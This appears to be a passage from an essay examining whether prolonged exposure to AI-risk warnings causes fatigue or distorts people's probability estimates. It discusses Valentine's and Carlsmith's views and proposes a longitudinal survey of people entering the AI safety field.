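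He gave two main reasons to suspect the alarm. The first was that some people may carry a very early distress that they can't recognise as their own, so they find it in the world instead, and when they gather they confirm each other's horror without ever being comforted. The second was that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He argued that this makes sense in a burning house but not in one that sinks into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay in a state of emergency for that long, and people end up exhausted while the house keeps sinking. He wanted the community to work towards a future it would like to live in, instead of only away from one it feared.

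Valentine's theory is almost the reverse of apocalypse fatigue. He thought that people who spend a long time among frightened people keep seeing the danger as dire, whatever happens outside the group, and wear themselves out. If he is right, veterans' probability estimates may be too high.

Many readers objected to the date. One replied that most people he knew with short timelines thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet start to 2028 would contradict few of their forecasts. Valentine had partly been responding to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in the discussion that he now put the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2028 at 50%. Others conceded that the public had heard mostly about the earliest dates and might feel misled if those dates passed quietly.

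A more basic objection was that a delay is weak evidence about the danger itself. Suppose someone in 2025 gives a 90% chance of superhuman AI this century, with 20% before 2028 and 70% after, and thinks it has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it comes. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is 27%. If 2028 arrives without superhuman AI, the chance that it comes later in the century is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and her overall estimate should fall only to about 26%. She can reasonably feel she has more time, but she has almost no reason to think the danger was imaginary.

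Valentine answered that the critics were discussing timelines when he had asked about motives. He wanted to know what they would expect to see by 2028 if distress were driving the focus on doom. The question is fair, but his own side would find it just as hard to answer. He admitted that his theory would be difficult to rule out, and he offered only his impressions as evidence of the buried distress. Like Lifton's concept of numbing, the theory could be used to explain any response as a symptom.

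If distress sets people's level of alarm, good news shouldn't reduce that alarm for long. Checking this is a better test of the theory than waiting for a predicted date to pass. Kokotajlo's comments are a small piece of evidence against the theory, because his feelings changed after his forecast did. He said his timelines had lengthened by about a year and that this had been "really nice, psychologically".

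People in the discussion also disagreed about effort. One agreed with Valentine about burnout but thought people should rest now and work hardest when the danger is close, the reverse of what Valentine proposed. Another said he had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, and would do much the same if his timeline became five years shorter or fifteen years longer.

Valentine's condition, that the situation in 2028 feels basically like the middle of 2025, looks unlikely to hold. By the spring of 2026 the forecasting panel had raised its expectations of AI, and in June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models.

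### When feelings arrive late

Carlsmith describes a gap between what he believed about AI risk and what he felt, which began long before he could have grown tired of warnings. He first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. After reading more, he came to think that the argument was strong and the stakes enormous, but it didn't feel real. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, but when he thought about AI risk he tried to picture tiny robots, and he wasn't good at it. He met other people in the field who were convinced but felt as little as he did, and for most of them this lack of feeling didn't seem to be a way of protecting themselves.

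At first he took his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong, but he later gave it less weight because people's feelings often lag behind what they know. A soldier may say before a war that he expects to see friends die, and still be unprepared when it happens. Similarly, people know they will die, but can still be shocked when a doctor shows them a scan.

In early 2023, after more than five years of thinking about the risk, he became more frightened as he tried the latest models, though he had expected models to get better quickly. He dreamed that he was at the launch of a terrifying new system and thought, "it's just like they said." Years of exposure to warnings had left him fairly calm until exposure to the technology itself alarmed him. Habituation would predict fear at the start and calm later.

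He also noticed some habituation, writing, "At the least, we get used to stuff fast." A person who once thought it would be alarming for an AI to pass a difficult programming interview may watch it happen while her daily life stays the same, and decide that it can't be what she was afraid of. Sometimes she will be right to relax, because the achievement meant less than she had thought.

He argues that feelings can affect the probability a person states. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of developing the kind of AI that could cause one at 65%. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of disaster if such AI was developed. Soon after publishing, he realised that if it appeared he would be much more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest, and decided that 5% was too low. He thinks he had relied on his feelings for the estimate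 at a time when nothing nearby was scary.

If other people arrive at their estimates in this way, habituation could lower stated probabilities after all. Someone who no longer feels anything when she reads about extinction might base her estimate on that lack of feeling and say 5% where she once said 20%. The psychological studies of everyday hazards suggest that people's judgments of likelihood are fairly separate from their fear, but people may rely more on their feelings when they have no past cases to count. Carlsmith's essay can't settle this, because it is one person's recollection of his own thinking, and his estimate went up.

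He doesn't conclude that people should try to frighten themselves. He warns that making disaster vivid can be bad for them, and that staying motivated is a separate skill from being accurate. He also accepts that fear can mislead people when the danger feels close. For example, someone with a phobia of flying may think a crash is much more likely as soon as she boards the plane.

### A study that could settle it

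Researchers could answer the question by recruiting people as they enter the field and questioning them every year for at least five years, and preferably ten. Each questionnaire would cover all three quantities:

- **Stated probability:** the chance of extinction and, separately, of permanent disempowerment, both by 2100 and within the next ten years, with further estimates for slow and rapid AI progress;
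- **Worry:** how afraid they have felt in the past week, and how often they have thought about the danger when they didn't want to;
- **Engagement:** hours of work, reading, donations and campaigning, checked against job records where people agree to it.

The researchers should keep the wording fixed for the whole study and vary the order of the questions, since answering one block can change the answers to another. People shouldn't see their previous estimates until they have given new ones, or they may repeat the old number to look consistent. The researchers could then show them both estimates and ask what had changed their mind. If someone cites a new safety technique or a slower forecast, others can examine that reason. Fatigue is a more likely explanation if someone says she just can't take the subject seriously any more.

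Most importantly, the researchers would have to keep surveying the people who leave. In the example of the 100 entrants, they would then have everyone's estimates, including those of the 50 leavers, and would see that nobody had changed their mind. Leavers have little reason to answer a survey about a subject they are tired of, so the researchers should pay them, offer a five-minute version, and collect several contact details at the start of the study.

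The study would also need, for comparison, people who hear the same news but spend less time on the danger. Applicants who narrowly missed a place on an AI safety fellowship would suit this purpose, as they would suit a test of whether insiders frighten each other.

A study that tracked the same people's estimates from one year to the next would need around 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of three percentage points, if the changes have a standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting a three-point difference between two groups would take nearly 400 people in each.

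The Forecasting Research Institute already has a panel of about the right size for the first of these tasks, and could add a few questions on worry and working hours at little cost. But its members joined knowing they would answer questions about AI for three years, so the people most likely to tire of the subject may not have joined.
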